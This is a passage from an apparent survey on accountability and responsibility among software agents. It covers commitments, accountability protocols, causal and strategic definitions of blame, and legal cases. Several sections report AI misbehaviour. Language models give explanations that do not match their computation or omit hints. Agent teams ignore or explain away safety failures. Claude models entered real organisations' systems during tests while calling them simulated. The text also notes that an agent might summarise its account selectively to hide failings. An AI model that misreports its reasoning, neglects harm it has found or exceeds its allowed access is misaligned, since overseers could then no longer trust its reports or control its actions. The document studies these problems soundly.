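- Compensation pays for the harm, such as the cost of hiring chairs for Friday night.
- A sanction penalises the responsible party, for example by withdrawing the next order.
- A guarantee of non-repetition changes the way of working, for example by requiring a backup carrier.

A remedy doesn't always presuppose fault. A tribunal may find that a contractor followed every safety rule and still recommend extra precautions.

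The account-taker also has to decide when a result is bad enough to ask about. A taxi driver who estimated 20 to 30 minutes and took 25 owes nobody an explanation for missing the 20-minute optimum, so Cranefield and Oren want agents to judge whether performance was good enough. Bad luck is harder to handle, because an agent that could always blame it would never be accountable. A city council whose drains overflow in a once-in-a-century flood can defend itself by showing that other councils also build for a once-in-twenty-years storm. How to represent such best practice for software agents is an open question.

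### Recording what each agent owes

The buyer agent can't judge the booking agent's conduct without knowing what the booking agent had taken on. The usual record of this in multi-agent research is a commitment. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, identified the main operations on commitments, and researchers now usually write them in this form:

$$C(\text{debtor},\ \text{creditor},\ \text{condition},\ \text{outcome})$$

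The debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition comes true. By accepting the job on Tuesday, the booking agent creates this commitment:

$$C(\text{booking agent},\ \text{buyer agent},\ \text{paid by Wednesday},\ \text{delivered by Friday})$$

Unlike an intention, a commitment comes from messages that both sides can read, so nobody has to look inside the booking agent to know that it exists. *Combining Practical and Dialectical Commitments* gives a life cycle for commitments, with the example of a manufacturer that commits to deliver goods if the customer pays. For the chairs, the main states are:

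| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The booking agent has accepted the job, and nobody has paid yet |
| Detached | The payment has arrived by Wednesday, so the booking agent now owes the delivery outright |
| Discharged | The chairs have arrived by Friday |
| Violated | The payment came in time but the chairs did not, or the booking agent cancelled after the payment |
| Expired | Wednesday has passed without a payment |
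| Terminated | The booking agent cancelled before the payment, or the buyer agent released it |

These states distinguish some of the possible explanations for the missing chairs. If the payment agent paid on Thursday, the commitment had already expired and the booking agent owed nothing. The booking agent violated the commitment if it took the cheaper Monday slot, but also if the van broke down, because the commitment covers only the outcome. The result also depends on how carefully someone wrote the condition. Without the Wednesday deadline, Thursday's payment would still have detached the commitment, and the booking agent would be in violation because of somebody else's delay.

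A debtor can delegate a commitment to another agent, which then becomes the debtor. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) presents a version in which the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. The booking agent therefore cannot give up that responsibility by handing the job to a carrier, much as in Norman and Reed's logic of delegation.

Only the creditor can release a debtor, which matters when several agents share a conversation. Suppose the booking agent has promised the buyer agent chairs for a restaurant, and the payment agent tells the booking agent that the chairs are no longer needed. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), this message is only evidence of what the buyer agent may have decided, and the booking agent should ask the buyer agent. The same applies if the buyer agent has cancelled and the payment agent then tells the booking agent to go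 ahead. Simpler rules, such as obeying anyone with the rank of manager, can go wrong because a speaker may be entitled to change one promise but not another.

Someone also has to establish that the debtor has done its job. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a debtor's report that it has finished does not discharge a commitment until the delegator verifies that the evidence meets the agreed terms. Insufficient evidence does not by itself make the debtor a violator, since the debtor may have more work to do. A commitment expires if nobody has resolved it by the end of its agreed period. This seems risky for creditors, because a debtor could keep quiet and let the commitment expire if its failure is hard to prove, as it might be with a badly researched report.

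### Systems built for accountability

*Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which clear commitments don't settle who is accountable. Carol hires Bob to spackle the walls of an old room and Alice to paint them white afterwards. Nobody has told Bob what colour of spackle to use, so he uses a dark one he already has open. Alice now needs twice as much paint and can't do the job as agreed. If we consider only her commitment, the failure is hers. But Bob departed from the usual colour, and Carol could have checked that the two jobs fitted together.

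Baldoni and colleagues want the parties to settle such matters in advance. They list five principles that a system must satisfy before anyone can determine accountability in it, though they don't claim that the five are enough:

1. All interactions that might call for an account take place within a single organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a role defined there.
3. An agent knows what powers a role carries before taking it on.
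4. An agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent can state what it needs in order to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject the request.

Their protocol, ADOPT, puts the last two principles into practice through an exchange of commitments. Suppose an organisation asks the booking agent to deliver the chairs, and the booking agent offers to do so if it is paid by Wednesday. Once the organisation accepts this condition and requests the delivery, and the booking agent agrees, the organisation owes the money. Once it pays, the booking agent owes the delivery. If the organisation cannot pay in time, it violates its commitment and the booking agent's expires.

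An agent that asks for too little is accountable for the result, because by naming its conditions it has declared the goal possible if they are met. A booking agent that forgot to ask for payment by Wednesday would therefore be accountable for losing the slot. By the same reasoning, Alice should have asked for white spackle. That seems harsh, since no agent could list every condition, and Baldoni and colleagues themselves observe that people leave out conditions that hardly ever change.

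The first principle is the hardest to satisfy in the delivery example, because three companies run the agents and no organisation defines all their roles. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems under one organisation, which can impose controls on every agent; shared environments with agreed rules; and the open internet, where there may be no common authority. The protocol also assumes that everyone can inspect a shared record of commitments. Without one, if a payment confirmation were lost, the buyer agent would treat the booking agent as owing a delivery, while the booking agent would treat the commitment as expired.

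A commitment to deliver is not a commitment to explain. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, add the second kind of duty. They start from an agent that fails to deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. Punishing the agent would achieve little. It would be more useful if the agent reported the tree to someone who could deal with it. They therefore define an accountability agreement:

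$$AA(x,\ y,\ r,\ u)$$

When condition $r$ holds, $y$ may ask $x$ for an account of task $u$, and $x$ must be able to give one. The agreement does not oblige $x$ to carry out $u$. $x$ can give an account only if it is responsible for $u$ or can get accounts from the agents that are. For example, the booking agent can account for the delivery only if the carrier has agreed to account to it.

Baldoni and colleagues show how to implement these agreements in JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents together with their environment and organisation. An agent in JaCaMo commits to missions, which are sets of goals. One rule obliges $x$ to provide an account when $y$ makes a legitimate request. Two others block a request if $r$ does not yet hold or if asking is not part of $y$'s mission. Another rule starts a recovery task once the account arrives. For example, if the account is that a yoghurt production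 line has run out of lids, the supervising agent orders more.

Designers can attach a recovery task only to a problem they foresee. An account in this system is only a list of relevant events, so the buyer agent could learn from it that the booking agent took a Monday slot, but not why.

### Questioning an account

Cranefield and Oren agree that commitments are important for accountability but argue that they are not enough. They consider Baldoni and colleagues' approach well suited to the information phase when the agents share a view of the task and a single report settles the matter. Agents from different organisations may have different knowledge, plans and rules, so they also need to be able to question and defend an account.

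In one fictional example, a human operator supervises drones and ground robots from several countries as they help after an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route. On its detour, the supply robot runs into an unmapped obstacle, and the supplies arrive hours late. The wounded people waiting for the supplies get much worse.

The operator asks for an account, and the supply robot provides its planned path. It did not take the direct route because the rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on an urgent rescue. The supply robot did not request a new aerial map because it had a rule that allows such requests only for missions above a certain priority and only if the current map is at least a day old. The mission had the necessary priority, but the map was only two hours old.

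The robot had followed its rule, but the rule was unsuitable for an earthquake zone. The operator lowered the age limit to one hour, ordered more frequent mapping and sent a large drone with the supplies. A list of events would have included the obstacle and the delay, but the operator had to ask a series of questions to find the bad rule.

The remedy then causes a new failure. The operator has postponed the drones' maintenance to make time for the extra mapping, and a few days later several drones stop working. A supervisor finds that the operator did not consult a technician and makes such consultations compulsory. Cranefield and Oren worry about this tendency to add a rule after every failure. They compare it to the way universities demand more and more paperwork from their staff, and they want remedies to apply only to the agents that need them.

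In an earlier paper, Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, described five properties that an accountable agent needs. The supply robot uses all of them:

| Property | What the agent can do | The supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-aware | Recognise what others expect of it, including that they may ask for an account | Knows that it has to deliver the supplies and answer to the operator |
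| Answerable | Keep enough information to answer later questions about its decisions | Can report the age of its map and the rule it applied |
| Argumentative | Take part in a longer exchange of challenges and justifications | Answers each follow-up question |
| Meta-cognitive | Change its own plans or rules as a result | Adopts the one-hour limit |
| Value-aware | Take human values into account when its actions affect people | Lets the rescue go first |

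In this scenario people do all the judging. A buyer agent that acted as account-taker would also have to decide whether an inquiry is worthwhile, recognise an adequate answer and choose a remedy. Cranefield and Oren present these as open research problems. They suggest that language models could advise on the debate and the remedy, because their training data contain many examples of people holding each other to account. But they add that researchers would have to find ways to reduce hallucinations.

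Choosing what to record and report is also difficult. The account-giver cannot predict which details someone will ask about, and its records may include confidential information about other customers. Sending the complete trace would overwhelm a human account-taker, so the account-giver has to summarise, which gives it a chance to leave out whatever makes it look bad.

### A language model's account of itself

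Accounts have two histories, according to work by Day and Klein cited by Cranefield and Oren. Officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year, and their accounts were meant to persuade. The steward of an estate had to present records that an auditor could check against clear standards. A language-model booking agent asked why it took the Monday slot can easily produce a persuasive account, but it is less clear that the account would satisfy an auditor.

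The supply robot could look up the rule it had applied. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the earlier choice. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates the sum, while another works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

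Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might be better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, but it can omit the factor that decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old by now, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

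Other evidence from 2025 suggests that these explanations have some connection to what happens inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intended when Lindsey also planted the word's concept in its earlier internal activity. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The ability was unreliable, however, and in a related test Claude Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

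The buyer agent should treat the booking agent's explanation as a claim to check. If the logistics firm's software recorded the carriers on offer, their prices and the slot the booking agent chose, these records can confirm or contradict what the agent reports about its actions, but they cannot confirm its reasons. An assurance that the agent will put punctuality first next time is weaker still, because it will have no effect on the next order unless the firm stores it in the agent's memory or changes the agent's instructions.

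### Goals that nobody has accepted

If agents are accountable only for goals they have accepted, a team can fail at something none of its members is accountable for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens with language models by comparing single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were given 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases. The business goal was to keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient, with treatment costing 4,000 dollars and discharge 500. It was impossible to meet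 both goals, because catching 95 per cent of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least 1,445 dollars. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders had no direct contact with one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

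The second task was to write a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's results when working alone nor the size of its gap on another task predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to leave the problem alone, explain it away or say that someone else should fix it. Keeping to an assigned part can be reasonable, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission may also cause harm. But no one had been made responsible for the safety of the whole program.

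The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the manager named one of the coders as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work. This table shows how much each arrangement improved the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged across the models:

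| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a lead brought the average team up to the level of a single agent, although it did not help every model. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, nor did having the coders review each other's work. This fits the idea that someone has to accept a goal and have enough control to achieve it. On the news task, a lead made almost no difference without a specification, and a lead with a specification recovered only about two thirds of the gap, possibly because a lead can't correct harm that nobody notices. In ordinary teams, an agent discovered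 harm in about 27 per cent of runs on the sepsis task but only 7 per cent on the news task.

The evidence for the explanation is also stronger on the sepsis task, where differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task they accounted for 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team designs at random, so the design caused the differences in safety. They did not assign the testing or fixing, so these behaviours may not have caused the improvement. Another Claude model classified the behaviour from transcripts, knowing how each run had turned out. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, which limits the bias but may not remove it.

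Ten more scenarios, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, gave some support for the same remedy. With Opus 4.1, teams that had an independent ethics lead scored higher on an ethics scale than a single agent did. Every model in the study came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

### Who bears the consequence

A software agent serving as safety lead can accept a task, but it has nothing to lose by failing, because it has no savings or career. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it might face a sanction. That holds if the agent's designer has programmed it to weigh sanctions when it chooses what to do. A language-model agent may take a penalty into account if its instructions mention one.

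Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes to give agents something to lose. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, could hold the buyer's payment until the seller has done the job. An agent could also put up its reputation as security for a loan. Holding payment works well for a computation if the seller can supply a cryptographic proof that the blockchain can check. For forty chairs, a reliable person or device has to report whether they have arrived. A reputation is poor security if an agent can start again under a new name. If the booking agent stakes money, that money comes from the logistics firm or from earnings the firm would otherwise receive, so the firm bears any loss and has a reason to improve the agent.

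Existing law also assigns responsibility to a person or company rather than to the program. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. In their commentary, the drafters describe such a program as a tool and hold the person using it generally responsible for the results. They foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's program, but its wording does not cover mistakes by their own agent. The restaurant owner therefore could not rely on that provision if the buyer agent ordered four hundred chairs.

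In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and this case was simple in one respect, because a single company ran both the chatbot and the website on which it appeared.

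The delivery involves at least three principals. The restaurant owner is responsible for the buyer agent's order, the logistics firm for the booking agent's acceptance and the payment company for its own agent. Connecting each agent to a principal does not determine how the principals should share the loss. More than one company may also be responsible for the booking agent if the logistics firm adapted a language model supplied by its developer.

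California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether other parties were also at fault. The logistics firm could not use its booking agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could still try to prove that the late payment lost the slot.

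## Deciding whether an agent is to blame for an outcome

To prove that the late payment lost the slot, the logistics firm has to show that the chairs would have arrived if the payment agent had paid on time. This is a counterfactual, so it does not appear in any record of the delivery. Computer scientists often evaluate counterfactuals with structural causal models.

### Causal models and the but-for test

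A structural causal model consists of variables, which represent facts that could have been different, and equations, which calculate some variables from others. Four variables are enough for the late payment. Each is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- $P$: the payment arrives by Wednesday
- $S$: the carrier keeps the Friday slot
- $V$: the van is working on Friday
- $D$: the chairs arrive on Friday

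$$S = P \qquad\qquad D = \min(S, V)$$

The carrier keeps the slot only if the money arrives in time, and the chairs arrive only if there is both a slot and a working van. Factors outside the model determine $P$ and $V$. In the actual case $P = 0$, so $S = 0$ and $D = 0$.

An intervention gives one variable a new value and recalculates the variables that depend on it, leaving everything else unchanged. Setting $P$ to 1 makes $S$ equal to 1, and $D$ then equals $V$.

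An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The late payment is therefore a but-for cause of the failure if the van was working on Friday. To make its case, the firm needs the date of the payment and the carrier's records for the van, and the equations must be correct. If the carrier would have given the slot to a bigger customer anyway, $S = P$ is false and the argument fails.

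### When two agents skip a check

Now suppose that the payment is on time but the carrier's confirmation gives the wrong date. The carrier corrects a date only if both the buyer agent and the booking agent report the mistake. Each would report it if it checked the confirmation, but neither checks. Let $B = 1$ if the buyer agent skips its check, $K = 1$ if the booking agent skips its own, and $E = 1$ if the error gets through:

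$$E = \max(B, K)$$

Either omission alone is enough to let the error through. In the actual case, $B$, $K$ and $E$ are all 1. Setting either $B$ or $K$ to 0 leaves $E$ at 1 because the other is still 1. By the but-for test, neither omission caused the failure, so each agent would escape blame because the other was also negligent.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that avoids this result. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a version of it that we can apply to the buyer agent's omission in four steps:

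1. Confirm that the omission and the failure both happened.
2. Look for a change to other variables that would make the failure depend on the omission. Suppose the booking agent had checked, so $K = 0$. The error then gets through if the buyer agent skips its check, but not otherwise.
3. Make sure that this change does not interfere with the way the omission leads to the failure. With $K = 0$ and $B = 1$, the error must still get through, even if we reset any intermediate events to what actually happened. It does, since this model has no intermediate events.
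4. Drop anything unnecessary. If the buyer agent skipped the check and also sent a thank-you message, only the skipped check is a cause.

The buyer agent's omission is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the booking agent's.

Resetting intermediate events matters when one possible cause takes effect before another can. Suppose the payment was late, the carrier gave the slot away, and the van then broke down. Neither the late payment nor the breakdown is a but-for cause, because either one alone would have stopped the delivery. Most people would still call the late payment the cause, since the chairs were never on the van. To get this result, we need to add a variable to the model for whether the breakdown strands the chairs. If the payment had been on time, the delivery would have depended on the van, so the breakdown looks like a cause at first. But the breakdown actually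 stranded no chairs, and when we reset the added variable to that value, the chairs arrive despite the breakdown, so the breakdown is not a cause. The late payment passes all the steps.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to this kind of reasoning because it relies on an imagined event that no agent could bring about, here a loaded van breaking down without stranding its load. In their example, two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Physics determines whose bullet arrives first, but Baier, Funke and Majumdar would hold both assassins responsible. The example is convincing about blame but less so about causation, since only one of the bullets killed the victim.

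*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a later version of the definition, which lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. We can no longer suppose that the booking agent had checked, so neither omission is a cause on its own. The two omissions together are the cause, and each is part of it.

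### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern also measure how close an action came to being decisive. If the action is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. If the action is not a cause, the degree is 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone and has a degree of 1. With the two skipped checks, each agent has a degree of 1/2.

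The six supporters' degrees add up to 6, so these numbers are not shares of a whole. They can also fall as more agents neglect their duty. If ten checks were necessary and ten agents each skipped one, each agent would have a degree of 1/10. This makes the measure more attractive for designing systems than for assigning fault. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to find components with a degree close to 1, on which a system depends too heavily.

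The numbers also depend on the choice of variables. In the four-variable model, a late payment and a broken-down van each have a degree of 1/2. Adding the variable for stranded chairs changes the degree to 1 for the late payment and 0 for the breakdown. Each company in a dispute would therefore have a reason to argue for the model that suits it.

A degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but an agent has to act on what it believes. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an action's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations that the agent considered possible beforehand:

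$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s}\Pr(s)\times(\text{degree of responsibility in situation }s)$$

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

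For the skipped checks, suppose the booking agent is certain that the confirmation contains a mistake and believes with probability 0.7 that the buyer agent will check it. The booking agent's omission has degree 1 if the buyer agent checks, because it is then decisive, and degree 1/2 if not. The booking agent's blame is $0.7\times 1+0.3\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.85$. If it thought a mistake was only 10 per cent likely, its blame would be 0.085.

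### The cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare what the agent did with what else it could have done. Let $a$ be the action it took, $a'$ an alternative and $\varphi$ the bad outcome. They first calculate how much more likely the action made the outcome:

$$\delta=\max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\varphi\mid a)-\Pr(\varphi\mid a')\bigr)$$

Here $\Pr(\varphi\mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome if we intervene to make the agent do $a$. They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost more:

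$$\text{blameworthiness}=\delta\times\frac{N-\max\bigl(c(a')-c(a),\,0\bigr)}{N}$$

The function $c$ gives the expected cost of each action, and $N$ determines how much costs matter. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest result among the alternatives.

Suppose the booking agent picked a carrier with a 0.9 chance of missing Friday, when another had a 0.1 chance and cost 5 units more. The increase is 0.8. With $N = 10$, the blameworthiness is

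$$0.8\times\frac{10-5}{10}=0.4$$

The discount is meant for cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made an avoidable death certain, but few people would blame him. For a booking agent, the cost of preventing a bad outcome is mostly its owner's money. Applying the discount would mean blaming the agent less because the logistics firm wanted to save on carriers, and a restaurant owner might reasonably refuse to count that cost.

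The choice of $N$ also has a large effect. The booking agent's blameworthiness would be 0.13 with $N = 6$ and 0.76 with $N = 100$. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require $N$ to exceed the cost of every available action but otherwise expect it to vary with the situation. A figure of 0.4 therefore means little until the parties agree on $N$.

Even without costs, this formula can disagree with Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame. For the booking agent's skipped check, again assuming that it is certain there is a mistake, the results are:

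| Its belief that the buyer agent will check | Chockler and Halpern's blame | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that is sure the other agent will skip its check expects its own check to achieve nothing, so its blameworthiness is 0. If both agents are sure of this, neither is blameworthy for an error that they could easily have prevented together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) responds to this problem by defining blame for groups.

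An agent can be blameworthy for an outcome it did not intend. Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that thing been the same whatever it did. The booking agent did not intend the delay if it would still have chosen the cheap carrier when both carriers were equally likely to be late. It intended to save money if it would have switched carriers once both charged the same. The logistics firm could check this with test orders in which the carriers have the same risk of delay or the same price.

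Someone also has to supply the probabilities. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) observes that most definitions of responsibility rest on examples that experts construct by hand, whereas a real system may involve thousands of variables. Hammond and Belle tried to learn the probabilities and costs for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula from records of past decisions. Their method assumes that the records include everything that directly influenced those decisions. If the booking agent had used the cheap carrier mainly for short trips and the records omitted distance, the carrier would look more punctual than it is. In the worst case, the computing time also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

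### Having a strategy that would have prevented it

Game theorists' definitions start from what an agent had the power to do. In *Distant group responsibility in multi-agent systems*, Yazdanpanah and Dastani (2016) call a group responsible for a state of affairs if the group has a strategy that would preclude it, whether or not it ever comes about. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) apply the idea to outcomes that have already occurred. They hold a group to blame for such an outcome if the group had a joint action that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did. Their example is a man who leaves a gun where a small child can find it. He neither intends nor forces the death that follows, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

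Akintunde and colleagues require this kind of guarantee for trust. Requiring it for blame can give a different answer from the causal definitions. Suppose two carriers offered a Friday slot, and the booking agent chose the one whose van broke down, while the other carrier's van ran all day. If we change only the choice, the chairs arrive, so the choice is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. But either van could have broken down, so the agent had no action that would have guaranteed delivery, and it is not to blame under Naumov and Tao's definition.

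The causal result depends too much on luck here, while under the strategic definition the booking agent would not be to blame even if it had chosen a carrier with a terrible record. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does better, because it gives 0 if the two carriers seemed equally reliable and a positive number if the chosen one seemed worse. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) also adds probabilities to the strategic approach, with a logic that combines them with time, knowledge and the power of groups.

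Strategic definitions can also assign responsibility to agents that acted well. Baier and colleagues consider a secret ballot of eleven voters in which candidate A loses 4–7. Any six voters could have secured A's victory, and nobody knew how the others would vote. Their method of dividing strategic responsibility for A's defeat therefore gives every voter an equal share, including the four who voted for A. Their causal definition, which they prove equivalent to the but-for test for groups, assigns responsibility only to the seven who voted against A.

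A strategy is of little use to an agent that does not know what it is. For example, if only one of two carriers has a free van, a booking agent may have to guess which. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) therefore requires that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) also defines responsibility in terms of both strategies and knowledge. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) argues that this requirement is still not enough when an agent makes several moves, because the agent may know how to reach a result through a move that leaves it confused.

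In basic "seeing to it that" (stit) logics, an agent sees to an outcome if the agent's choice guarantees it and the outcome was not already inevitable. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, compares this with preventability, using Montana's executive clemency procedure as it stood in 2014. A board could deny a prisoner's petition, which ended the matter, or recommend clemency to the governor, who could grant or refuse it.

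If the board denies the petition, the preventability definition does not hold it responsible for the prisoner staying in prison, because it had no strategy that guaranteed release. The governor might have refused anyway. But the board did see to it that the prisoner stayed, because its denial guaranteed that outcome. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible in both senses and the board in neither. The two would exchange roles if the governor decided first. The payment agent is in the same position as the board when it denies the petition, because paying late guaranteed that there would be no delivery, although paying on time could not have guaranteed one.

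For a series of moves, Shi credits an agent with seeing to an outcome only if the agent made the last decisive choice and was able to guarantee the outcome at every point from the start. A doctor who ignores a dying patient for six days and provides a certain cure on the seventh gets no credit for seeing to the recovery, because the patient could have died in the meantime.

The strategic approach has a computational advantage. Baier and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given group is responsible. Under the version of Halpern and Pearl's definition that Chockler and Halpern use, deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete even if every variable has only two values. But Baier and colleagues' algorithm is polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible sequence of moves and would be enormous for agents that exchange many messages.

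### Whose beliefs count

Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness both need a set of beliefs as input, but neither specifies which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame relative to the doctor's own beliefs is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had. A third option is to use the doctor's beliefs after the death. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have considered each of the three relevant.

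Judging blame only by the agent's own beliefs would excuse carelessness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely. Similarly, a booking agent that never reads carriers' reviews would be blameless for choosing a bad carrier.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) judge responsibility by what an AI system should have believed. They consider systems in which an AI model, such as a language model that grades essays, can pass difficult cases to a person. If the model makes a mistake without asking for help, they hold both the model and the designer of the mechanism for requesting help responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. Asking would not have prevented the mistake in that case, so the failure to ask is not a but-for cause. Their verdict is better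 understood as criticism of how the system decided than as a finding about what caused the mistake.

A standard of reasonable belief also suits language-model agents because investigators don't have to establish what the model believed. They can ask what a competent agent would have concluded from the evidence in the trace, though this requires agreement on what counts as competent.

The choice of standard matters for the four incidents examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but people had misconfigured the tests and left a connection open. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September,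 it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model's reasoning clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps. When separate copies of the model were shown the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The model's blameworthiness is therefore low if judged by the belief it stated, but much higher if judged by the belief it had the evidence and ability to form. This does not excuse the people who set up the tests. Their misconfiguration was also a but-for cause, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

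## Dividing blame among several agents

When several agents could have prevented a failure only by acting together, each of them may have an excuse that the group lacks. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives each fisherman a blameworthiness close to 0, because he estimated that his restraint would change almost nothing. That estimate was correct, so he can't be faulted for carelessness either.

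### Blame for a group

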